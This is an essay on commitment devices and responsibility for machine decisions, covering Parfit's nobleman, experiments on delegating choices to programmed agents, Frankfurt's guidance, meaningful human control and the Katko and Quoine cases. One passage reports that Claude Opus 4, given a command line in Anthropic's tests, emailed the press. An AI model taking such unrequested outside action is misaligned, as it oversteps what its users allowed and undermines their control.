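The router's decision is fairly easy to defend. The woman favoured it at breakfast and will be glad of it the next morning, and even at eleven she doesn't deny that she will be tired. Ulysses was also grateful once the ship had passed the island. These judgments depend on the change of mind being short and on what the person thinks of it afterwards.

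Parfit described a case without this advantage. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

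The young man's side has a good deal in its favour. He foresaw this request and made the document to defeat it. He expected wealth to change his mind, and the influence of wealth is a poor reason to think the new opinion is better. His wife made her promise to the young man, and Parfit thought she might well believe that her middle-aged husband couldn't release her from it, because he was no longer quite the same man.

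But the older man is the one who has to live without the land. He may have learned something, perhaps that peasants on a neighbouring estate lost their new farms to moneylenders within a year. He could also point out that people don't usually get to control their later lives in this way. Parfit himself considered a man who in his youth wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. If he no longer cares about poetry at fifty, he seems to have no reason to write poems. The young nobleman could reply that his socialism was a judgment about what he owed to other people, whereas the wish to be a poet was mainly about the man himself.

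Someone could also side with neither man, on the grounds that the peasants should have the land if they have a just claim to it, whatever either man wants, and that the young man's sincerity doesn't create such a claim. This seems right about what should happen to the land, but it leaves open whether the document reflects the nobleman's values. The best answer is probably that it reflects the values he had when he signed it and conflicts with those he has now. Asking whether he would have chosen the same arrangement doesn't help, because the young man would and the older man wouldn't.

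Most changes in an owner's values are less dramatic. An owner who once lost 50 from a needless call may later lose 150, because she has befriended the local police officer and hates wasting his time. With the old setting, the device now makes calls she doesn't want. She never intended the setting to commit her to the old figure, so even her earlier self would tell her to change it.

### Experiments on choosing in advance

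Experimental economists have often compared decisions made in advance with decisions made at the time. In the strategy method, a participant says beforehand how she would respond to each thing another player might do. In the direct-response method, she responds after seeing what the other player has done. The first method is close to setting an alarm, and the second to making the call oneself.

*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveys 29 comparisons of choices made in advance with choices made at the time. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. In some of the studies, the same people chose in advance and could then change their minds. Only two of 63 people did so in a study on insurance. In a trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return, 15% changed their choice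 after learning what the first player had done. In a search task, decisions made by hand matched the participants' earlier strategies in about 92% of cases. Some people may have left their choices alone out of laziness or a wish to seem consistent, but the figures still suggest that most advance decisions in simple games hold when the time comes.

Punishment was the clearest exception. All five relevant studies found less of it when people chose in advance. In one, 56% of participants who had just been deceived and treated badly punished the other player, compared with 28% of those who decided beforehand. In another, where punishing cost little, the figures were 42% and zero. If the methods made no difference, all five studies would find less punishment in advance about one time in 32. Participants were more willing to retaliate on the spot than in advance, whereas Schelling worried that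 people who threaten to retaliate would lose the will to do it. A device set in advance might therefore be milder than its owner.

Later work has mostly found little effect on cooperation. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) reports no significant difference between the two methods. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) also reports none when participants gave a full plan for games in which players take turns to stop or continue. Differences could still appear in theory because, as Chen and Schonger point out in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, the methods are equivalent in money but may not be in utility. For example, a participant may enjoy writing down a punishment for an insult that never comes.

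Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch studied the same contrast with machines. Their best-known paper, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), is about self-driving cars. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans recruited online each played with three other people. Each time the car stopped, participants could turn on the air conditioning for comfort or leave it off for the environment. Over ten rounds, half chose in the moment and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed the car left the air conditioning off significantly more often.

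*User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports five experiments with 1,225 participants in total. According to Carne, programming made selfish short-term rewards less prominent in people's thinking. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game, and it appeared again in an abstract game without cars. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* later found that Chinese participants also cooperated more when acting through programmed vehicles. Participants also cooperated more when the system's initial decisions, which they could change, were more cooperative. Some of what looks like an owner's advance choice may therefore come from the maker's default.

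The effect of programming was about the same for people who rated themselves as selfish and people who rated themselves as generous. This result counts against the idea that programming lets people act on their real values, free from the discomfort of a hot car, because in that case selfish people should program selfish cars.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (2018), suggests that the machine itself matters little. Participants in one experiment could accept or reject unfair offers of money. They rejected more offers through an agent than in person, and deciding ahead of time without an agent had a similar effect. De Melo and colleagues call this fairer behaviour, but rejecting an unfair offer is also a form of punishment. Seen that way, their result is the opposite of what Brandts and Charness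 found, so the evidence doesn't show whether people are harsher in advance or on the spot.

Delegation made cheating easier in the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, but it may also help people keep to a shared effort. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) shows that a group can need both commitment and adjustment. In its experiment, six players each started with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90% chance of losing everything. The group would reach 120 if everyone paid 2 in every round.

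Some participants played directly. Others picked one of five ready-made agents or set up their own, and could not intervene once the game had started. Eight of the 12 groups that played directly reached the target (67%), compared with 13 of the 15 with ready-made agents (87%) and seven of the eight with customised ones (87.5%). Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the agents worked as commitment devices, because a participant who felt betrayed in the fourth round couldn't stop paying in the fifth. But with so few groups, direct players would do at least this much worse about one time in six even if delegation made no difference. Players' earnings varied more in the groups with agents, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

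A larger experiment by an overlapping team gave a less encouraging result. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 115 groups of four. The target was 80, the risk of loss was 50%, and a surprise second game let participants reprogram their agents. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played directly reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 that delegated. The gap was largest when players could choose among five amounts, with success rates of 91% for direct play and around 50% for delegation. With only three amounts, there was no significant difference.

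People who delegated were at least as generous as those who acted for themselves. They contributed in more of the rounds, and when players had three amounts to choose from, their groups paid in more overall. But their groups' totals varied widely around the target, with some overshooting and others falling just short. Players who acted for themselves could watch the account and adjust their payments. After a failure, people raised their agents' contributions for the second game, but this was too late for the group that had already lost its money. The smaller groups and lower risk make it hard to compare the two experiments directly. At a 50% risk, a player who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps 20 units on average, the same as one who pays a fair share in a group that succeeds, so some groups may not have minded failing. Even so, the scattered totals seem much more likely to result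 from agents being unable to respond to new information than from a change in what their owners wanted.

### Settings that have gone out of date

Suppose the alarm's owner loses 50 from each needless call, so calling whenever the alarm triggers gains her an average of 0.90 a night. Her mother then moves in and walks through the hall on half of all nights, but nobody changes the alarm. It now triggers on about 51% of nights without a burglary, up from 2%. The probability of a burglary after a trigger falls from 0.045 to about 0.002, and calling after every trigger now loses the owner an average of nearly 24 a night.

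The owner has all the information she needs, because she knows that the alarm is armed and that her mother can't sleep, but she hasn't connected the two facts. Her values haven't changed, and no burglar has reacted to anything, yet she would have chosen another setting if the installer had asked her about a relative who walks about at night. The calls about her mother therefore don't reflect her values, although they follow her instructions exactly.

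The simplest remedy is revocation, letting the owner cancel or change a setting whenever she likes. It will work well here because the police will come every other night until she acts, but it works badly for mistakes that nobody notices. Suppose she turns off the hall sensor for her mother's sake, and her mother moves out a year or two later. The sensor stays off, and the owner may not think of it again until a burglary, which would take about 1,000 nights on average at her home's burglary rate. She also can't revoke a setting while she is asleep or has no phone signal.

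Expiry doesn't depend on her remembering. The setting lapses after a fixed time unless she renews it. Let c be the trouble of renewing it, L the loss on each night that the setting is out of date, and λ the probability per night that the change happens. If she reviews the setting every T nights, an unnoticed change lasts about T/2 nights on average. Her cost per night is then roughly

c/T + λLT/2

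This is lowest when T = √(2c/λL). If the sensor is off while the hall is empty, she loses the 0.90 a night that the alarm was worth. If a review costs her 10, and her mother is equally likely to leave on any night and stays 500 nights on average, she should review the setting about every 105 nights.

The formula assumes that she thinks about it each time. Many people would press "renew" without reading the message, just as they accept new terms of service. The maker also has to decide what the device does when nobody answers. An alarm that switches off when its setting expires leaves the house unprotected if the owner is in hospital. One that returns to the factory setting might call the police about her mother again.

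Neither remedy suits a device installed as a commitment. If the owner can cancel any call, she is likely to cancel the ones that make the alarm a deterrent. Burglars may even exploit her ability to cancel, as in the film *How to Steal a Million* (1966), where a thief repeatedly sets off a museum's alarm with a boomerang until the guards turn it off. Ulysses would have revoked his order as soon as he heard the song. An expiry date on the nobleman's document would have let him keep the land by waiting.

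A delay can sometimes separate a passing wish from a real correction. If the woman with the router can change its hours only with a day's notice, she can still adjust them before a holiday, but she can't get another hour of videos at eleven tonight. The nobleman's change of mind lasted for decades, so a delay wouldn't have stopped him, and he had to rely on his wife. She could also have distinguished a husband who missed his income from one who had discovered that the gift would ruin the peasants, whereas a simple device has to treat both requests alike.

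Banks fit safes with time locks, which delay opening. During the day, the manager sets the hours when the safe can be opened. Nobody can open it at night, so there is no point in threatening her then. The same lock would be a serious problem if a clerk were shut inside.

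## Whether the device's decision is the owner's own

A bank manager who sets a time lock at noon cannot override it at two in the morning. If a thief fails to open the safe that night, the manager has in a sense kept him out while asleep at home. But if a clerk is shut inside, it would be odd to say the manager is refusing to release him. The owner of an alarm that calls the police while she sleeps is in a similar position. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a person's own act, and courts have had to decide the question in cases involving a shotgun and a trading program.

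### The driver coasting downhill

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves it, and the driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he may never touch the brake or turn the wheel. Frankfurt thought the car was still moving under the driver's guidance, because the driver was prepared to intervene if necessary and in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci defends this idea in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* and describes guidance as a passive form of control, which a person can have without doing anything.

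Frankfurt was arguing against the view that a movement counts as an action because of what caused it. Donald Davidson, who held the best-known version, thought the cause had to include a suitable desire and belief. On this view, the alarm's call to the police seems to count as its owner's action, because it resulted from her desire for someone to call them about burglars and her belief that the alarm would do it.

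But the right cause doesn't seem to be enough. In a well-known example that Di Nucci discusses, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which tramples the enemy to death. The man's desire caused the death he wanted, but he had no control over the pigs, so it is implausible that he intentionally shot his enemy dead. Similarly, suppose the alarm's siren startles a burglar, who falls down the cellar steps and is still there when the family comes home. The owner wanted him caught and her alarm brought that about, but she didn't catch him.

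On Frankfurt's view, whether the owner guides the call depends on whether she can stop it. If she is awake at home and has ten seconds to cancel the call, she guides it as the driver guides his car, even if she lets it go through without touching the screen. If she is asleep in the cottage with her telephone off, she doesn't guide it, just as a driver asleep at the wheel doesn't guide his car, even if he would be pleased with its course.

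Being able to cancel is also not enough if the owner can't tell whether she should. The driver can see the road, but a message reading "movement in hall" gives the owner little information. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a 2025 paper, makes the related point that having a person supervise a machine doesn't guarantee effective supervision, particularly if the machine works at a speed and scale far beyond human capabilities.

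The alarm's readiness to intervene on the owner's behalf doesn't mean that she guides it. Frankfurt considered behaviour purposive if it adjusts to overcome interference, as an alarm does when it redials a busy line. But he didn't think all purposive behaviour was under a person's guidance. Carter gives Frankfurt's example of pupils that dilate when the light fades. The movement is purposive, but the person doesn't guide it, and it isn't her action. Likewise, the sleeping owner doesn't control the redialling.

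Unlike her pupils, though, she chose the alarm. She could have changed its settings or unplugged it on any day between March and August. If she was paying attention and was prepared to change it, but left it alone, she was coasting in Frankfurt's sense. In that case the policy was under her guidance for those five months, even though the call at ten past three was not. This doesn't apply to a setting she had forgotten about, because she wasn't prepared to change it.

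### Whether the alarm's map is part of hers

The call could still be the owner's if the alarm were part of her. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a person's mind can include things outside her body. Their first example is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can turn a shape ninety degrees on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, but turning it in their heads takes about 1,000. They therefore often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers say we would call this process thinking if it happened inside the head, and they see no reason to call it something else when it happens on a screen.

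Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs, which Gertler considers the more contentious part. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers think that before Otto opened the notebook, he already believed the museum was on 53rd Street, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory.

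They don't think this is true of everything a person can look up. At the end of the paper they list four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts on such matters without consulting it.
- The information is directly available to him without difficulty.
- He accepts it automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

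They are less sure that the fourth is necessary.

The alarm's record of a man its camera picks up in the hall has none of these features. The owner doesn't consult the record before acting, can't reach it while she is asleep, and has never endorsed it. If she saw it, she would probably wonder whether the man was her brother. The photographs of her family are a slightly better candidate, since she supplied them and believes they show the people who live in the house. But Otto reads his notebook himself, whereas the software uses the photographs without her.

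Clark and Chalmers accept that the link between a person and a resource may sometimes break, because brains also lose some of their abilities in sleep. But the resource must generally be there when the person needs it. The alarm is there when its owner needs it, but its record isn't available to her when the alarm decides.

Counting the record as her belief would also have strange results. Clark and Chalmers say that if Otto had written 51st Street by mistake, he would believe that the museum was there. By the same reasoning, if the software mistook a coat for a man, the owner would believe that there was a man in her hall, even while she was asleep two hundred miles away.

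Some devices fit the four conditions much better. Suppose a deaf woman wears a wristband that vibrates when someone enters her hall. She has worn it for years, checks it without thinking, and gets up whenever it vibrates. Her mental map of the house fairly plausibly includes what the wristband registers. But she then decides for herself whether to call the police. The theory best fits devices that inform their owners, whereas the alarm is useful because it acts without informing its owner first.

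Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, would deny that even the wristband is part of its owner's thinking. They accuse supporters of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that something is part of a thinking process because it is connected to one. They also argue that thinking must involve content that doesn't depend on convention. Ink in a notebook lacks such content, since it refers to a museum only because people have agreed to use words that way.

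Adams and Aizawa's second argument depends on the dispute between Dennett and Fodor about the coin machine. If Dennett is right that all content is derived, requiring underived content would exclude brains as well as notebooks. Critics also complain that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of how underived content arises. But the alarm's record fails even Clark and Chalmers's more generous conditions, so we can decide about the alarm without settling these questions.

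### Where one agent ends and another begins

Clark and Chalmers ask what belongs to a person's mind. *Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022), a LessWrong discussion, concerns the wider question of where to draw the boundary around an agent. johnswentworth notes that he often identifies with his car when driving, and that people who lose a limb stop identifying with it, so the skin is not an obvious boundary. A boundary also isn't enough to make something an agent, since one could draw a boundary around a rock and claim that it wants to do whatever it does.

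johnswentworth's solution is to consider only agents that influence things far away, meaning that many intermediate steps lie between the cause and the effect. For example, someone planning a party acts weeks before it happens. Most of what she does has no effect on the party, since the details fade out. She influences it only through a small summary that survives all the steps, such as the date, the guest list and the cake order. He suggests treating this summary as the agent's actions. The boundary can then move quite a lot without changing which agent one is describing.

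This works well for the alarm. The owner set it up in March, and by August the only things from that day that still affect what happens in the hall are a few photographs, a sensitivity setting and the fact that she armed it. These facts describe her influence on the burglary whether we draw the boundary around her alone or around her and her alarm. This may be why "I had the police called" and "the alarm called the police" both sound natural, and why orthonormal could find nothing that he and Nesov would predict differently.

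But the maker also influences the hall through a small summary, the program and the default settings, so we could just as well draw a boundary around the maker and the alarm. One reader raised a similar problem, asking whether the agent is the person, the rock or both when a person presses buttons according to a rock's internal state. johnswentworth replied that the post wasn't meant to answer this, although some boundaries are clearly more natural than others.

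Vladimir Nesov, who apparently wrote the original comment about the alarm, suggested in a reply to the post that an agent is spread over possible situations as well as over space. On this view, an agent is a collection of the things it would do in different circumstances, most of which never occur. The parts usually share one design, as every cell in a body contains the blueprint for the whole, but Nesov thought that parts with different designs could also belong to one agent if they were well enough integrated.

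The owner and her alarm could be such an agent. She handles the situations in which she is at home and awake, and the alarm, which has a very different design, handles the rest. Her policy includes the calls the alarm would have made on nights when nobody came. On the 2009 view, her map played no part in the alarm's decision. Even if that is true, on the later view the decision could belong to a larger agent that includes her.

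Nesov counts the parts as one agent because they influence each other's behaviour. Mutual influence can't be enough, because a burglar and the owner also influence each other. The burglar stays away because of what the alarm would do, and the owner chose her policy with burglars in mind, but nobody would count the two as one agent. Nesov asked for "sufficient integration" but didn't explain how much is sufficient, so on his view we may treat the alarm as part of the owner, but he gives us no reason to.

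### Tracking and tracing

Frankfurt's driver has to be at the wheel, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, think a person can control a device from much further away. They write mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some critics of these weapons want an operator to approve each attack shortly beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that this doesn't guarantee control if the operator merely presses a button when a light comes on. They also argue that control doesn't require closeness in time and space. They propose two other conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

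A device meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The condition is adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win, and you leave the room. While you are out, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see him serve for the match, switch off, and conclude that he is the champion. Play later resumes and he wins. Your belief is true, and you had good reason for it, but you don't know that he has won, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

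A device can be right by luck in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs very well, but was actually detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

By Nozick's standard, the motion alarm in the earlier example responds to burglaries fairly well. Its many false calls don't necessarily mean that it fails to track the owner's reasons, since she may think the protection justifies them. But if the town starts charging for false calls and she changes her mind, the alarm will keep making them unless she changes the setting, because it responds to movement in the hall and not to changes in her reasons.

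Changing a device's surroundings can improve tracking, as can better software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane. Similarly, the owner could shut the door between the kitchen and the hall so that the cat never reaches the camera.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the device understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly blame her for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver who cannot control her car when she crashes is still responsible, because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, we would trace responsibility for the crash to whoever did it.

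Users also have a duty to check a device before using it. Van den Hoven's example is a pilot whose aircraft has a system for avoiding collisions. If he fails to check it before take-off and later finds that it won't let him do what he should, he may be responsible for any resulting accident, even though he could do nothing at the time. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in his duty, that person may be responsible. Designers must not make checking unduly difficult.

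The alarm's owner can meet the tracing condition while she is asleep, because she knew when she armed the alarm that it would call the police about an unfamiliar face and that an innocent visitor might be angry with her. This explains why she owes her brother an apology. It also explains what Frankfurt's account left out, since she chose to let the alarm act when she could not intervene.

The three tests give different results for four calls to the police:

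| What happened | Could she have intervened? | Did the alarm respond to her reasons? | Did she understand what it would do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief came in, and she watched the screen and let the call go ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief came in while she was asleep in the cottage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her brother came to water the plants, and she had forgotten to tell the alarm | No | No | Yes |
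| The sensor triggered falsely, and the alarm called because of the maker's threshold, labelled "recommended" | No | No, it responded to the maker's | Only in part |

In the last case, somebody at the company chose the threshold, knew what it would do, and could expect complaints. The maker, rather than the owner, may therefore satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that someone's reasons guide the device, and that person may be a designer or a legislator. A device that meets their conditions is under human control, but not necessarily its owner's. To conclude that the decision was the owner's own, we have to check that she herself satisfies both conditions.

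The conditions also don't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon responds to her bad reasons and she understands it perfectly, so it is under human control and she is to blame.

### Software that rates job applicants

An employee who uses a device at work may have had no part in choosing it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a woman in a human resources department whose software scans applicants' CVs and rates them. Nobody has trained her properly, and she doesn't know that the software is unsuitable for some of the jobs she uses it for. Her managers encourage her to use it for everything, and she doesn't have time to assess the candidates herself.

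The software fails the tracking condition, because its ratings don't follow what she considers good reasons for hiring someone. Suppose she wants a careful worker, and the software gives higher ratings to people whose CVs resemble those of past employees. Her decisions may look reasonable for months, like those of the software that recognised wolves by the snow. But if a careful person with an unusual CV applies, the software will reject him, and she won't know that there was no good reason to.

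It also fails the tracing condition in her case, since she doesn't understand what it can do. If the rejected man asks her why, she can truthfully say that she had to rank the candidates and the rating seemed the fairest way to do it. Loi and Spielkamp think no reasonable person should be satisfied with this answer. They add that the man may be entitled to an explanation from her but not from her boss, who decided how much training and time she would have.

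Whether anybody meets the tracing condition depends on what the managers knew. If the supplier told them that the software was unsuitable for these jobs and they imposed it anyway, the rejection traces to them. They are in much the same position as the alarm's owner, while the employee is more like a babysitter told to leave the alarm on. If the supplier told them nothing, we have to trace the rejection further back.

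Loi and Spielkamp also give an example of an app that benefits its user without being under his control. A man with very misguided ideas about his ideal partner uses a dating app. He signs a consent form for an experiment without understanding it, and the app gives him the worst match by its own calculations. The two get on because the match is nothing like what he asked for. The app has served his interests, but Loi and Spielkamp deny that he controlled it in any meaningful sense, since he would have refused the match if he had known how the app chose it. An alarm could likewise serve its owner well without her controlling it, for instance if a software fault made it call the police on the one night that a thief wore a mask of her husband's face.

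### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some devices we would find nobody to hold responsible, however far back we went. He called this the responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about it to predict its behaviour and has enough control to change it.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
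3. Neither of them can therefore justly be held responsible for it.
4. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Step 1 is easier to attack than step 2. A person can be responsible for something she couldn't predict if she knowingly took the risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. He can't predict the result, but he chose to rely on the coin and can't blame it afterwards. Similarly, an owner who buys an alarm that learns from experience knows that it will sometimes call about the wrong people, even though she can't tell which.

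The reply is weaker if the device does something nobody had considered. Someone who tosses a coin knows that it can only land heads or tails. The people who gave Claude Opus 4 access to a command line in Anthropic's tests could expect it to make mistakes with files, but they had less reason to expect it to email the press. Knowing that a device may do something strange doesn't tell users what to guard against, so it seems harsh to hold them responsible for every strange thing it does. The maker is in a better position to discover such behaviour, and once a system card has described it, users can no longer claim to be surprised.

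A gap can also arise when the relevant people know different things. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody meets the tracing condition. The makers of a face-recognition alarm may know that it works badly in poor light but think the customer is responsible for where she puts it, while the customer assumes from the picture on the box that it will work there.

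Better training and clearer instructions could close this gap, so it is no reason to give up the machine. It is also questionable whether anyone escapes blame, since the programmers could have warned the commanders, and we can blame them for not doing so even if they never expected what happened. Requiring one person to have the complete picture is a sensible rule for designing an organisation, but it may excuse people too easily when the organisation fails.

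Loi and Spielkamp doubt that learning machines are the source of the problem. Software whose rules its programmers fully understand can leave responsibility just as unclear if the people using it are poorly trained and under pressure from their superiors. They also insist that delegating to a machine is still the person's own act, which is close to orthonormal's position on installing the alarm. This doesn't make everything the machine does fully the person's own, and they call the implications "more complex."

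In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) proposes to settle this question with a mandate, an authorisation that states what an AI agent may do for a person and that the person can revoke. The paper is theoretical, reports no experiments, and comes from a company that develops AI. Ferreira calls the person who gives the mandate the principal, and uses "owner" for whoever keeps the agent running and can shut it down. For example, if a security company runs a householder's alarm from its own computers, the company is the owner and the householder is the principal. Under Ferreira's proposal, the householder is answerable for what the alarm does under her mandate, and the company is responsible if there is no mandate.

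Such a rule would ensure that somebody is always answerable, which is useful when a company and its customer blame each other. But a mandate justifies holding the principal responsible only to the extent that she understood it. If she authorised the company to call the police "when appropriate" and didn't know that its threshold was a tenth of hers, it would be unfair to make her answer for every call.

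It is easier to decide who owes compensation than who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal connection, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. A town, for example, can charge the owner for a false alarm without deciding whether she was at fault.

### Shifting blame to a machine

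People may also blame an owner less because a machine was involved, whether or not they should. After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares on German flights rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people are blamed less when they delegate a decision to a machine.

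The researchers recruited 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whose answers would determine another participant's bonus. Some chose between their own answers and another person's, while others chose between their own and those of an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The researchers then drew one of the ten answers at random, and the other participant got the bonus if it was right.

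Participants also stated how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person who had made this choice for them, up to €4 either way. They did so in advance for each possible case. The average rewards were as follows:

| Outcome and group | Used own answers | Delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, could delegate to a person | €2.03 | €2.09 | €0.07 |
| Success, could delegate to a machine | €2.38 | €2.70 | €0.32 |
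| Failure, could delegate to a person | €0.73 | €0.83 | €0.10 |
| Failure, could delegate to a machine | €0.85 | €1.30 | €0.44 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant; chance alone would produce one that large about 4% of the time. Feier and colleagues conclude that people could shift blame for a failure to a machine but not to another person.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it appears. An effect that is significant in one group but not in the other may still be the same size in both. The effect of delegating was about 35 cents larger with a machine than with a person, and the reported figures imply that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Participants also judged failures before they happened, and other experiments have found that people punish less when they decide in advance than when they respond to something that has just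 happened.

The participants didn't seem to expect lenient treatment. About 56% delegated when offered a machine and 46% when offered a person, a difference that could easily be chance. They were more likely to delegate if they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues describe their study as an early step and warn that people who notice this leniency may learn to exploit it. Other researchers worry about the opposite mistake, blaming a human operator for an accident she couldn't have prevented. In either case, how much people blame an owner is a poor guide to how much of the decision was hers.

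### The spring gun in the farmhouse

Courts have to answer such questions, and one of the clearest answers comes from a case about a crude burglar trap. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa. After ten years of break-ins, they had boarded up the windows and put up signs against trespassers. In June 1967 Edward tied a shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door, but put up no sign warning of the gun. He first aimed it at the height of a man's stomach, then lowered it at his wife's suggestion so that it would hit the legs.

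The next month, Marvin Katko came in through a porch window to look for old bottles and jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun went off and destroyed much of his lower leg. He admitted to theft and paid a fine of $50, then sued the Brineys. A jury awarded him $20,000 for his injuries and $10,000 in punitive damages.

The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), reasoning that an owner may not do with a mechanical device what he would have no right to do in person. If Briney had been in the bedroom, he could have shot an intruder who threatened his life, but not a man collecting jars, so he had no right to leave a gun there that would shoot such a man.

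Briney couldn't have intervened, so on Frankfurt's account he wasn't guiding the gun when it fired. The tracing condition explains the result much better, since he had built the device and knew what it would do. The gun fired when the door moved, so it would have shot a firefighter or a child too. Like the commander's unlawful weapon, it put into effect the bad reasons of the man who set it.

The one dissenting judge thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure an intruder or only to frighten him. Briney testified that he didn't intend to injure anyone, but he had aimed the gun at leg height. If he had only wanted a loud noise, he could have aimed it at the ceiling. The way an owner sets up a device can be better evidence of what they intended than what they say afterwards.

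Under the court's test, the owner of an ordinary alarm may have the device call the police for her, because she would have the right to call them herself if she were in the hall and saw a stranger.

### The trading program with a price of ten

Briney knew what his gun would do, but in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its program acted with nobody watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program written largely by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. The program set its prices from other traders' offers. If there were too few offers, it used a fallback price that Boonen had written into it and offered to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each.

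In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped the exchange's own program from creating new offers. The events that followed were all automatic:

- B2C2's program found too few offers and fell back on its price of 10 bitcoin.
- The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough security for their loans.
- It therefore closed their positions by buying ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

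The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid roughly 250 times that. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine discovered this the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. Under the law that applied, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and took unfair advantage. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

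B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so the majority looked to the knowledge of its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken trader would accept a price of 10, and whether he had set the program to take advantage of such a mistake. The relevant period ran from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made, so what he realised the next morning did not count. The court found that he had no such knowledge or intention during that period, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

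Under this approach, what the alarm's owner learned after she set it up would also count. Suppose her brother phoned on Tuesday to say he would water the plants the next day, and she left the alarm armed without adding his photograph. Her knowledge on Tuesday would count against her, but what the police told her on Wednesday would not.

Lord Mance, a former judge of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, dissented and would have set the trades aside. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew about the trades at the time would have concluded. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, since nobody would knowingly pay 250 times the market price.

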